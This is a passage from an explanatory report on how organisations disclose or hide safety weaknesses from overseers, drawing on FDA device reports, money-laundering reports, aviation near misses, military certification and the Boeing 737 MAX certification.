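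The scheme began as a reasonable attempt at triage. A former official told KFF Health News, in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, that about 15 reviewers faced thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. With a spreadsheet, they could look for new problems or a sudden rise in old ones. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren, the head of FDA's device centre, likewise argued that the scheme had freed reviewers to work on less understood risks. FDA granted 108 exemptions under the scheme.

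Doctors and hospitals could no longer see the problems. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while the separate channel received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. One surgeon saw a stapler lock up during an operation, searched the public database and found nothing. Robert Califf, who was the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

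FDA already had the stapler data, but it began a safety review only after the KFF investigation appeared, and later tightened its oversight of the devices. The timing suggests that outside attention mattered, though FDA might eventually have acted on its own. FDA closed the channel in June 2019, but companies can still summarise some malfunctions each quarter. These summaries are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year, so it still needs a way to sort them.

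### Too many reports: banks and suspicious activity

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the government when they suspect a customer of laundering money. These reports concern the customer's conduct, so they are not self-reports. They are still a useful precedent because banks, like companies with ambiguous safety findings, often cannot be sure whether they have anything to report.

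The economist Előd Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how high fines can make such reports useless. Suppose a bank thinks there is a probability *q* that a transaction is money laundering. A report costs the bank *c*. If it stays silent and the transaction is laundering, it expects to pay a fine of *f*, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. In a simple version of the argument, the bank reports when

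*qf* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > *c*/*f*

A higher fine lowers the level of suspicion at which the bank reports. Take a bank with 10,000 transactions. A hundred look very suspicious and have a 30% chance of being laundering, 900 look slightly odd and have a 1% chance, and the other 9,000 have a 0.01% chance. A report costs $100, and investigators have time to check 100 reports. (All these figures are invented.)

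| Expected fine per missed case | Bank reports if suspicion exceeds | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $20,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 39 | about 4 |
| $2 million | 0.005% | 10,000 | about 40 | 0.4 |

With the larger fine, the bank reports up to ten more real cases, but investigators find far fewer. In the last row, the bank reports everything, so investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Takáts found that American evidence was consistent with this prediction. He proposed lowering fines and charging a fee for each report. In the example, a $1,900 fee would return the bank facing a $20,000 fine to its original 10% threshold.

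The damage depends on investigators not being able to tell strong reports from weak ones. If the bank ranked its reports honestly, investigators could check the top 100 and still find 30 cases. But a bank that files mainly to protect itself gains little from ranking carefully, and it might worry that ranking a report low would look bad if the case turned out to be real.

Takáts's result complicates the case for heavy penalties for silence. A company that knows it has caused harm may need the threat of a large penalty before it will report, but the same threat leads a company with only a vague doubt to report everything. An overseer could reserve the heaviest penalties for failing to report weaknesses the company had clearly recognised, and be more lenient about honest misjudgements. That would reduce defensive reporting but also give staff a reason not to write their doubts down.

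### No one obliged to act: near misses at Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, published its final report a year later.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) counts 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial airplane near the airport were less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Analysts calculated these figures from radar data, not from self-reports by pilots or controllers.

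The actual reports gave a much weaker signal. Air traffic controllers must report certain events to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both employs them and regulates aviation. In 11 years they filed 172,518 of these mandatory reports about the airport's airspace, and 90 of them described close calls between helicopters and airplanes. Airline pilots filed about 18 such reports a year through a voluntary programme. The Army required reports of accidents but only encouraged reports of near misses, and it had none from the area.

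A few of the voluntary reports were very specific, however. Among those that NTSB reviewed from 2010 to 2024, controllers complained of having to handle helicopters and airplanes at the same time, pilots described conflicts on the approach to runway 33, and others reported helicopters flying too high. All three problems were present on the night of the collision. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, the jet was circling to runway 33, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the helicopter route's maximum altitude.

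The radar counts may include legal close passes, because pilots could fly close to one another if one of them agreed to keep clear by sight, and the data do not show when that had happened. Cockpit systems at Reagan ordered pilots to avoid another aircraft 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so an analyst who ranked airports by this common measure would have had no reason to pick out Reagan. To notice the risk there, someone had to group the encounters between helicopters and airplanes and check where they took place.

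The NTSB found that the FAA did not regularly combine its data on risky encounters. FAA software flagged them one at a time for quality-assurance staff, and investigators told a hearing that reviews took place case by case, Gizmodo reported. FAA staff were also supposed to review the agency's helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that they had, and apparently nobody noticed that the reviews weren't being done.

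Controllers and helicopter operators had seen the danger without this analysis. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* describes how they raised concerns about known conflict areas, but the FAA did not act on their recommendations. Within six weeks of the crash, the NTSB urged the FAA to close the nearby stretch of the helicopter route whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off from its opposite end, which the FAA could have done years earlier.

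NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA write an objective definition of a close encounter and keep a public database of such encounters. The definition may matter more than the database, because the FAA cannot set the number of encounters that requires a response until it decides what counts as too close. For example, a rule might require a named official to change a route, or explain in writing why not, after the third encounter within 500 feet on that route in one month.

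### Lack of capacity, authority or will

A regulator may fail to act because it lacks the staff, the legal power, or the will. These causes can look the same from outside, and an agency will usually prefer to blame its budget. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, made this distinction after the GM audit. In *Statement of CAS Executive Director Clarence Ditlow*, he used "lack of will" to mean accepting a weaker remedy than a national recall because the manufacturer resisted one.

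Authority is the easiest of the three to check, because an outsider can read the law. An overseer that lacks authority has often read the evidence and said publicly what should happen, but others ignored it. The NTSB, for example, had made earlier safety recommendations that the FAA did not carry out. The FAA did have the authority to act, since it controlled the helicopter routes. Staff can also have a power without knowing it. Three of NHTSA's eight main screeners did not know that their division could demand information from carmakers before opening an investigation.

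When the problem is a lack of capacity, an agency's work slows for every company and recovers when the agency gets more people or better tools. EPA's publication of risk reports fits this pattern fairly well. Publication stopped when one person retired, and EPA published 3,900 reports in 2022 as it moved to automate the process.

The clearest sign that an overseer lacks the will to act is its failure to take an easy step that it had the power to take and knew it should take. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, NHTSA discovered in November 2004 that a major maker of recreational vehicles was not reporting death and injury claims. NHTSA took no action until September 2014. Even with only 13 screeners, the office could have sent a letter in that time. In another case, two NHTSA employees telephoned a carmaker in late 2011 or early 2012 about inconsistent data and never got a full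 explanation. NHTSA did not pursue the matter until October 2014, when the company itself admitted omitting about 1,700 death and injury claims.

A decision made higher up can also leave an office short of staff. Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters, but an Army official told the NTSB that the department had declined to pay for it. An outsider therefore has to look at both what an agency asked for and how it used its staff. EPA told The Intercept that the previous administration had never asked Congress for the money its chemicals programme needed. The agency had requested significantly more for 2022, which supports its claim that it wanted to fix the problem, but it had also kept staff on the pizza tracker while the risk reports accumulated.

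## What do military reporting systems show?

In the armed forces, the unit that reports a weakness and the overseer that receives the report usually belong to one chain of command. This should help in some ways, because a commander can order a repair without going to court, and a ship's captain who admits that his crew is untrained does not lose customers to a competitor. But the commander also influences the captain's next promotion, and the commander's own superiors want the ship at sea. In several well-documented cases, senior officers knew of a weakness, or knew that the reports they received were unreliable, and continued operations anyway.

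### False reports in the US Army

Wong and Gerras, retired Army officers who worked at the Army War College, found in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) that American Army officers routinely certify training and inspections that never took place.

The Army has required its companies to do more training than they had time for. In 2002 Wong added up all the training that higher headquarters required of a company, a unit of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. The total was 297 days, 41 more than the 256 training days available to company commanders. That count was old by 2015, but in 2012 the Army's inspector general had also found that companies preparing to deploy could not complete all their mandatory tasks at any of the 16 locations he inspected.

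Wong and Gerras held discussions with "scores of officers" at five sites to find out what they reported instead. They spoke to captains at two bases, majors at a third, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Most at first denied ever making a false report, but after about 20 minutes, officers began describing examples. One captain said that in squads of nine soldiers, the cleverest took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, though he expected them all to break down if anyone ordered him to move them.

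Pentagon staff officers who received the compliance data told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust it, and one said he used to send in inaccurate data himself. The reports were still useful because each headquarters could pass the good news on to the one above. A headquarters that rejected a subordinate unit's report of 100% compliance would presumably have had to explain a shortfall of its own.

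An officer who honestly reported 85% risked looking like the only commander who had failed, at a time when the Army was cutting jobs. Reporting a false 100% carried little risk because few people had any reason to challenge it. The volume of paperwork that overwhelms civilian regulators also wears down the people who produce it. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some soldiers did not report contact with the enemy because every report required a set of PowerPoint slides.

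Officers reported some things honestly. They said their calls to evacuate casualties were fast and accurate, because they understood what the calls were for. But each officer decides alone which reports matter. Some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental gunshot, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline. One captain changed a report to place a lieutenant farther from a bomb blast than he had been, because the lieutenant might otherwise have been evacuated for a possible brain injury and the platoon had no other leader.

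Wong and Gerras do not give the number of participants or say how they chose them, and they did not compare the stories with records, so they cannot say what share of reports is false. Officers whom they kept pressing after a denial may also have told them what they seemed to want to hear. But people gain little by confessing to false reports, and the inspector general's finding does not depend on confessions, because if no company could finish its tasks, any company that reported finishing them was wrong. The study provides good evidence that false certification was common and tolerated, but much weaker evidence of how often the lies concerned anything dangerous, since many of its examples involve minor courses and forms.

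Wong and Gerras recommend that the Army impose fewer requirements and accept honest reports of 85% compliance. They also suggest checking minor requirements by sampling or auditing, and requiring officers' signatures only for important matters.

### Routine waivers and the 2017 collisions

On June 17, 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan. On August 21, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. Seventeen sailors died in the two accidents. The Navy had plenty of accurate information about how poorly prepared its Japan-based ships were.

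A Navy crew has to earn a certification in each of its mission areas, such as seamanship or air warfare, and renew it on a fixed cycle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been following these certifications since 2015. By June 2017, 37% of those held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, up from 7% in January 2015, as Pendleton, a GAO director, testified in *Navy Readiness* (2017). More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months. They expired because the planned schedule for these ships gave 67% of their time to deployment, 33% to maintenance and none to training. Ships based in the United States had 26% for training.

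A ship with an expired certification could keep sailing if it had a waiver called a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, or RAMP. The captain had to describe the risk, the steps the ship would take to reduce it, and a plan to recertify. Headquarters was then supposed to make an informed decision about using the ship. According to Military Times (2017), ships with these waivers stayed on patrol after their qualifications had lapsed in areas as basic as navigation and damage control.

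Waivers like this are reasonable if they are rare. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that nearly every Japan-based ship had at least one expired certification covered by a RAMP. Almost all the plans listed lack of training time as the cause and rescheduling the training as the remedy, which did nothing about the risk in the meantime. Federal News Network reported that the Fitzgerald had 15 expired certifications out of 22, and the McCain had seven. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, told Congress that this was "normalization of deviance", a sociologist's term for how people come to accept departures from a standard when nothing bad follows at first.

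In 2015, GAO warned the Defense Department about the risks of basing ships overseas. The department answered that the Navy was well aware of the risks and had accepted them because regional commanders wanted more ships present, according to Federal News Network. The department also agreed to adopt a sustainable schedule and reported that year that it had drawn one up, but in August 2017 officials told GAO that the new schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review. The department had generally agreed with all 14 recommendations that Pendleton listed in his testimony but had carried out only one.

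The Navy's review found that headquarters handled the waivers ship by ship and did not recognise how much risk had built up across the fleet. Average time at sea for the fleet's cruisers and destroyers rose from 116 days in 2015 to 162 in 2016, and every mission counted as a priority. No independent organisation oversaw certification. These findings partly excuse headquarters, but the fleet-wide figures came from the Navy's own data, and anyone at headquarters could have added them up.

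Valid certifications might not have prevented the collisions. In February 2017, assessors watched the Fitzgerald's crew practise navigation and noted poor communication with the bridge in most of the exercises, but they left this pattern out of their summary. On the McCain, the crew lost track of which console controlled the steering. Two sailors on the bridge were on loan from another ship, and the records listed them as qualified from the day they arrived, although neither had requalified on the McCain. An expired certification was stronger evidence that a crew was getting too little training than a current one was that a crew was getting enough.

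In October 2017 the U.S. Navy cancelled every RAMP. A ship that operates outside the rules must now notify a four-star admiral. By November 2018, the expired share had fallen from about 41% to 3%, according to Stars and Stripes, or 9%, according to The Maritime Executive. By either figure, a problem the Navy had treated as an unavoidable consequence of its missions shrank within about a year once waivers became hard to get.

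### The Osprey's unresolved risks

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. A joint program office manages the aircraft for the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy. When the office's engineers identify a part that could fail, they write a risk assessment that scores how bad the result would be and how often it is likely to happen.

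Moldafsky, another GAO director, testified in *Osprey Aircraft* (2026) that the office had identified 79 such risks since 2010 and closed 45 of them by June 2025. Nineteen of the remaining 34 were open, meaning the office had not yet analysed them or responded with a fix. It was monitoring the other 15 for trends. Six of those 15 were hazards of military flying in general, such as bird strikes, and the office did not expect to close them.

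That leaves 28 unresolved risks specific to the Osprey. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for between six and 14 years, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). Eight were "serious" and potentially catastrophic, with a median age of ten years, Marine Corps Times reported. Another 18 were "medium", a rating that combines severity with likelihood, so a medium risk could still destroy an aircraft. (These two groups leave two of the 28 unaccounted for.)

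The Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, published its own review in the same month. It counted differently and included some risks that the program had already reduced and accepted. According to The Air Current, the review listed 12 potentially catastrophic risks that engineers expected to occur at least once per million flight hours, and 16 that they expected less often. Each of the first 12 may look tolerable alone, but together they add up to at least 12 expected occurrences per million flight hours. NAVAIR admitted that it did not regularly reassess the accumulated risk of aircraft in service, the same mistake the Navy had made with its waivers.

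Engineers first saw the V-22 Osprey's clutch slip and re-engage violently in 2010 and classified the fault as serious, but the program had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023. In June 2022, the fault brought down an Osprey in California and killed five Marines. In November 2023, an Osprey's gearbox failed off Japan and eight people died. The program office had assessed gearbox risks before that crash but had not communicated the results, accident investigators found. According to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025), NAVAIR counted 12 accidents of the most serious class in four years in its review. Seven involved failures of parts that the program had already identified as risks.

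A risk that has stayed open for years is not by itself proof of neglect. Some fixes need new metal or a redesigned gearbox, and three services with different priorities have to agree to pay. One engineering assessment estimated that purer steel would cut the risk of a certain gear failure by 85% but leave it in the same risk category. The U.S. Marine Corps says that 29 catastrophic risks have been eliminated since 2006, and NAVAIR maintains that the Osprey is airworthy under its current controls. Human error also makes up 138 of the reported causes of serious Osprey accidents, while failed parts make up 73.

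But engineering difficulty does not explain why crews went without a warning or why nobody had clear responsibility for closing a risk. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 all proposed changes, but none included a way to track whether anyone made them. Units told GAO that their top safety problems included overworked mechanics and inexperienced aircrew, but the program office ruled these out of scope because the services control staffing and training. The Defense Department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations in December 2025, but GAO still listed them all as open in July 2026. NAVAIR expects to finish the full gearbox fix in 2034.

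### The Nimrod safety case

The Osprey's engineers wrote the risks down and scored them, but a hazard on the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was missed. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The official Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct close to a fuel tank. Design changes made decades earlier had created the hazard, and a recent safety study should have caught it.

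The study was a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote it between 2001 and 2005 for a project team in the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser. On paper, there was a self-report, an overseer and an outside check.

Haddon-Cave found that all three had failed. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and it did not tell its customer how many. The project team then disposed of the remaining hazards without proper analysis. QinetiQ supported the result without having read the reports. People at all three organisations assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and Haddon-Cave said this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork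 exercise. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, during which officers had learned to put budgets ahead of airworthiness.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and a regulator independent of those who bought and flew it. In April 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, which writes the rules for military flying and audits compliance. Named senior officers, called duty holders, became personally accountable for the risk to life in the aircraft they operate. GAO found roughly this kind of accountability missing from the Osprey program.

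The authority is still part of the Ministry of Defence, so it is independent of the operators but not of the minister who funds them both. Its effect on safety is hard to measure because fatal accidents caused by poor airworthiness are rare in a fleet as small as Britain's. A fall in deaths after 2010 could also have other causes, since the Nimrod left service that year and combat flying in Afghanistan wound down over the next few years.

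### Physical evidence and SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has the best reputation of any military safety system. It began after USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had most likely burst and flooded the engine room.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan described the background to Congress in 2003, when NASA was seeking lessons after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints might have been defective. The Thresher went to sea even though the shipyard had these results.

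SUBSAFE deliberately covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that bring it back to the surface in an emergency. It divides authority over those parts. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but a separate technical authority sets the standards, and only it can approve a departure from them. If a valve does not meet the specification, the manager can choose among the repairs that the engineers consider acceptable but cannot decide to accept the valve as it is. A third office, for safety and quality assurance, checks that everyone has followed the rules.

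The programme also requires "objective quality evidence", the Navy's term for a measurement, test result or observation that someone else can verify. For a welded pipe, this could include the composition of the metal, the welder's qualifications and the inspection results. A manager's assurance that the weld is sound does not count. Auditors examine each submarine before certification, and other audits cover the shipyards and offices that do the work.

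A submarine without SUBSAFE certification can operate only under restrictions, much as a nuclear regulator can keep a reactor shut down. A crew or shipyard that opens a certified system for repairs must document and retest the work. When certifications expired on the destroyers in Japan, the ships sailed after a form was filled out. Under SUBSAFE, missing evidence stops the submarine until someone supplies it or the technical authority accepts a documented exception.

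By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 21 more by now. It has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. No certified submarine has ever been lost at sea.

But much of that improvement came before SUBSAFE. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost only three submarines. One had a battery explosion, one collided with another ship, and the third was the Thresher, the only one that clearly fits the kind of failure SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. One such loss in about 18 years implies 3.5 over the next 63, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3%:

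e^(−3.5) ≈ 0.03

That still favours the programme, but a rate based on a single accident is very uncertain. If the true rate without the programme had been one loss in 40 years, the Navy would still have had about a 20% chance of a clean record.

Other navies give mixed evidence. The Soviet Union lost several nuclear submarines to accidents in the same period, so modern submarines are not safe by default. But Britain's Royal Navy, which has its own procedures, has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951. It is also unclear from the American record which part of SUBSAFE matters most, because the U.S. Navy improved its designs and shipyard work at the same time as it introduced the new controls. No certified submarine has sunk before or after 1985, when the Navy created the separate safety and quality assurance office after a review raised doubts about how well people were following the rules.

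A better argument for SUBSAFE is that its requirements match a known cause of failure. If they had applied to the Thresher, the Navy would have had to keep the submarine in port after the ultrasound results until the other joints were tested. The programme does much less about dangers it does not cover, such as navigation errors. In 2005, USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed and one sailor died, though SUBSAFE's standards may have helped the damaged submarine reach the surface.

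Physical evidence can also be false. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness test results for more than 240 batches of steel cast for submarine hulls. Decades of audits did not expose her, because the paperwork was complete and the numbers met the standard. A colleague eventually noticed altered records. No hull is known to have failed, but the Navy had to work out which submarines contained the weak steel. Independently repeating the tests on a few castings a year (a *back-check*) would probably have caught her much sooner.

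## What happens to weaknesses disclosed only inside an organisation?

An honest record of a weakness may not protect anyone outside the organisation that keeps it. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. That airline had investigated and warned its own pilots, but not TWA's.

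NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) explains the mistake. A controller cleared Flight 514 for its approach when it was still 44 nautical miles from the airport, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain thought this allowed him to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was the altitude for a later part of the approach and only slightly higher than the mountain. He noticed that his chart gave 3,400 feet for an earlier stretch, but after discussing it with his crew, he decided that the clearance permitted the lower altitude.

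In January 1974 the other airline, which NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System identifies as United, had started a programme that let its pilots report mistakes anonymously and without punishment. In October one of its crews reported descending to 1,800 feet too early at Dulles. The airline contacted the FAA-run control tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and, unless they were busy, would watch the flights on radar. It also reviewed the chart with several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It decided it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its own crews a notice telling them to check the other minimum altitudes before descending.

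The test with the pilots was weaker than it probably seemed. Suppose one pilot in ten would misread the clearance, and the airline asked five. The chance that all five would read it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The test would therefore miss the error more often than not, even though the error would occur regularly at an airport with dozens of such approaches a week.

The US Air Force and TWA itself had already warned the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed as a contributing cause the FAA's failure to resolve this confusion, which the agency had known about for several years. So a formal report from United might have changed little at the FAA. United may even have made one. An official named Connell told AOPA, a pilots' association, that the airline had raised the confusion with the FAA, which said it did not know what to do with the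 information.

TWA's pilots, however, could have used United's notice immediately. There was no system for passing such details to crews at other airlines, according to *CALLBACK*, a newsletter for pilots from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

### Why organisations keep weaknesses internal

The warning could stay inside United without anyone being dishonest. The rules required crews to report faulty navigation equipment, but the FAA had no formal system for reporting a dangerous procedure near an airport, so nothing required anyone to report the near miss. United also seems to have believed it had dealt with the problem. An airline that sees only one crew misread a clearance can reasonably call it pilot error. On the morning of the TWA crash, another crew approaching Dulles received a similar clearance, asked the controller for the minimum altitude, and landed safely. Anyone who had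 known about both cases would have had better reason to suspect the clearance.

A less innocent reason for not reporting a weakness is the commercial cost. A company that would lose by reporting has a motive to interpret an unclear reporting trigger narrowly, and its staff may come to believe that interpretation.

*Attorney-client privilege* can also keep a weakness internal. In the United States, it lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. The Supreme Court applied it to internal investigations in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The court ruled that the answers were privileged, but that the government could still question the employees about what had happened.

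Legal privilege protects what an engineer tells the company's lawyer about a cracked pipe, but not the fact that the pipe is cracked. If the law requires companies to report cracked pipes, the company must still report this one. However, an overseer who does not know about the crack will not know whom to question. A company can also have its lawyers direct a safety review mainly to make the findings privileged. It may then limit who reads them to preserve the privilege, which may keep them from the people who could fix the problem.

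### Candour and its limits

The best argument for confidentiality is that people write more honestly when nobody will use the record against them. United knew about its near miss because it had promised anonymity. Witnesses who wanted a reporting system with immunity told the NTSB that others had kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA opened its own reporting programme in May 1975, but AOPA says the programme had received no reports after six months. Pilots had reason to be cautious, since the FAA could take away their licences.

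Suppose, using invented figures, that pilots at an airline have 100 near misses a year. They would report 50 in confidence, but only five if the regulator could read every report with the names attached. With full access, the regulator would see five reports and the airline would have 45 fewer to learn from. If the reports stayed confidential, the airline would have all 50, but the regulator would learn nothing from them unless the airline passed on the lessons without the names.

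United could have sent the same notice to the FAA and every other airline without breaking its promise, which covered only information that would identify the people involved. The NTSB praised the programme but called it "most unfortunate" that the incident had not led to a wider warning. An overseer can still learn about a hazard when a pilot's name is withheld, but it may never do so if the promise protects the company.

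Candour also achieves little if the people who could fix a weakness dismiss the record or never see it. Boeing's engineers were often candid.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs, and the crashes killed 346 people in total. On each flight, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

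The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails.

In 2012 Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react if MCAS activated when it should not. One pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds, the time FAA guidance assumes. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures that are likely to kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. In an email that November, an engineer asked whether Boeing should design for the slower pilot, since some pilots might not recognise the problem in time.

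Boeing then repeated the ten-second finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS's requirements between 2015 and June 2018, by which time the aircraft was already carrying passengers. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing any of these documents with the FAA, and that no rule required it to.

One slow reaction in a simulator is weak evidence, and Boeing's documents also recorded that four seconds was typical. But the slow result would still have been a reason to test more pilots, because the FAA had little evidence of its own. A panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

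Other employees raised questions about the design itself. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed, and Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. That June, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, engineers asked about faulty sensor data and repeated activations. A colleague answered that he did not consider it a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight the system and gradually end up far out of trim, which is roughly what happened in both crashes. Attendees at a meeting a few days later decided that no redesign was necessary.

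The FAA allows certain Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, to check on its behalf that designs follow the rules. At least four of them knew about the ten-second result, and others raised doubts about the sensor in 2015 and 2016. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

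The warnings did not reach the top of Boeing's programme either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds. He said he learned about the test while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

Courthouse News reported that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the redesign, but the agency's certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the inspector general also found Boeing had failed to submit certification documents describing the change.

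Within hours of the MCAS redesign's approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He wrote that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, and the officials responsible did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he made the request.

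Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with this customer alone. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

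### The warning light that did not work

The 737 MAX was also supposed to have a cockpit alert that lit up when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert was a standard feature, but it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for a separate display of the sensor readings. Fewer than 20% had done so.

In July 2015, Boeing's software supplier accidentally made the alert depend on the optional display while fixing another fault, and Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing the mistake. Boeing found the problem in August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered service, and decided to delay the correction until 2020, when a new version of the aircraft was due. An authorized representative consented to the delay. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018, it gave Lion Air a manual that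 described the alert as working.

By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with an alert that did not work. It did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the crash. Boeing argued that the alert only gave pilots supplementary information and that its senior leaders had not known about the fault. The FAA agreed that the alert was not necessary for safety, but said every aircraft had to have a working one because it was part of the approved design.

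Both arguments about safety may be correct, since the alert did not require any specific action from pilots. But the same Lion Air aircraft had the same faulty sensor on the flight before the crash and landed safely, so a working alert might have led mechanics to the sensor that night. Boeing had judged the alert unimportant on its own, at a time when hardly any pilots knew that one bad sensor could activate MCAS.

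### The legal outcome

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay a penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, and $500 million to a fund for the victims' families. The penalty only took back what Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training, although grounding the aircraft cost the company many times more.

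Boeing was charged only over the deception of FAA officials who set training requirements. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials about when MCAS could operate. The charge was not based on the simulator test, the engineers' doubts or the inoperative alert. In March 2022, a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual prosecutors charged.

In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for payments and investments of about $1.1 billion. The judge dismissed the case that November, nearly five years after the first agreement, without a conviction.

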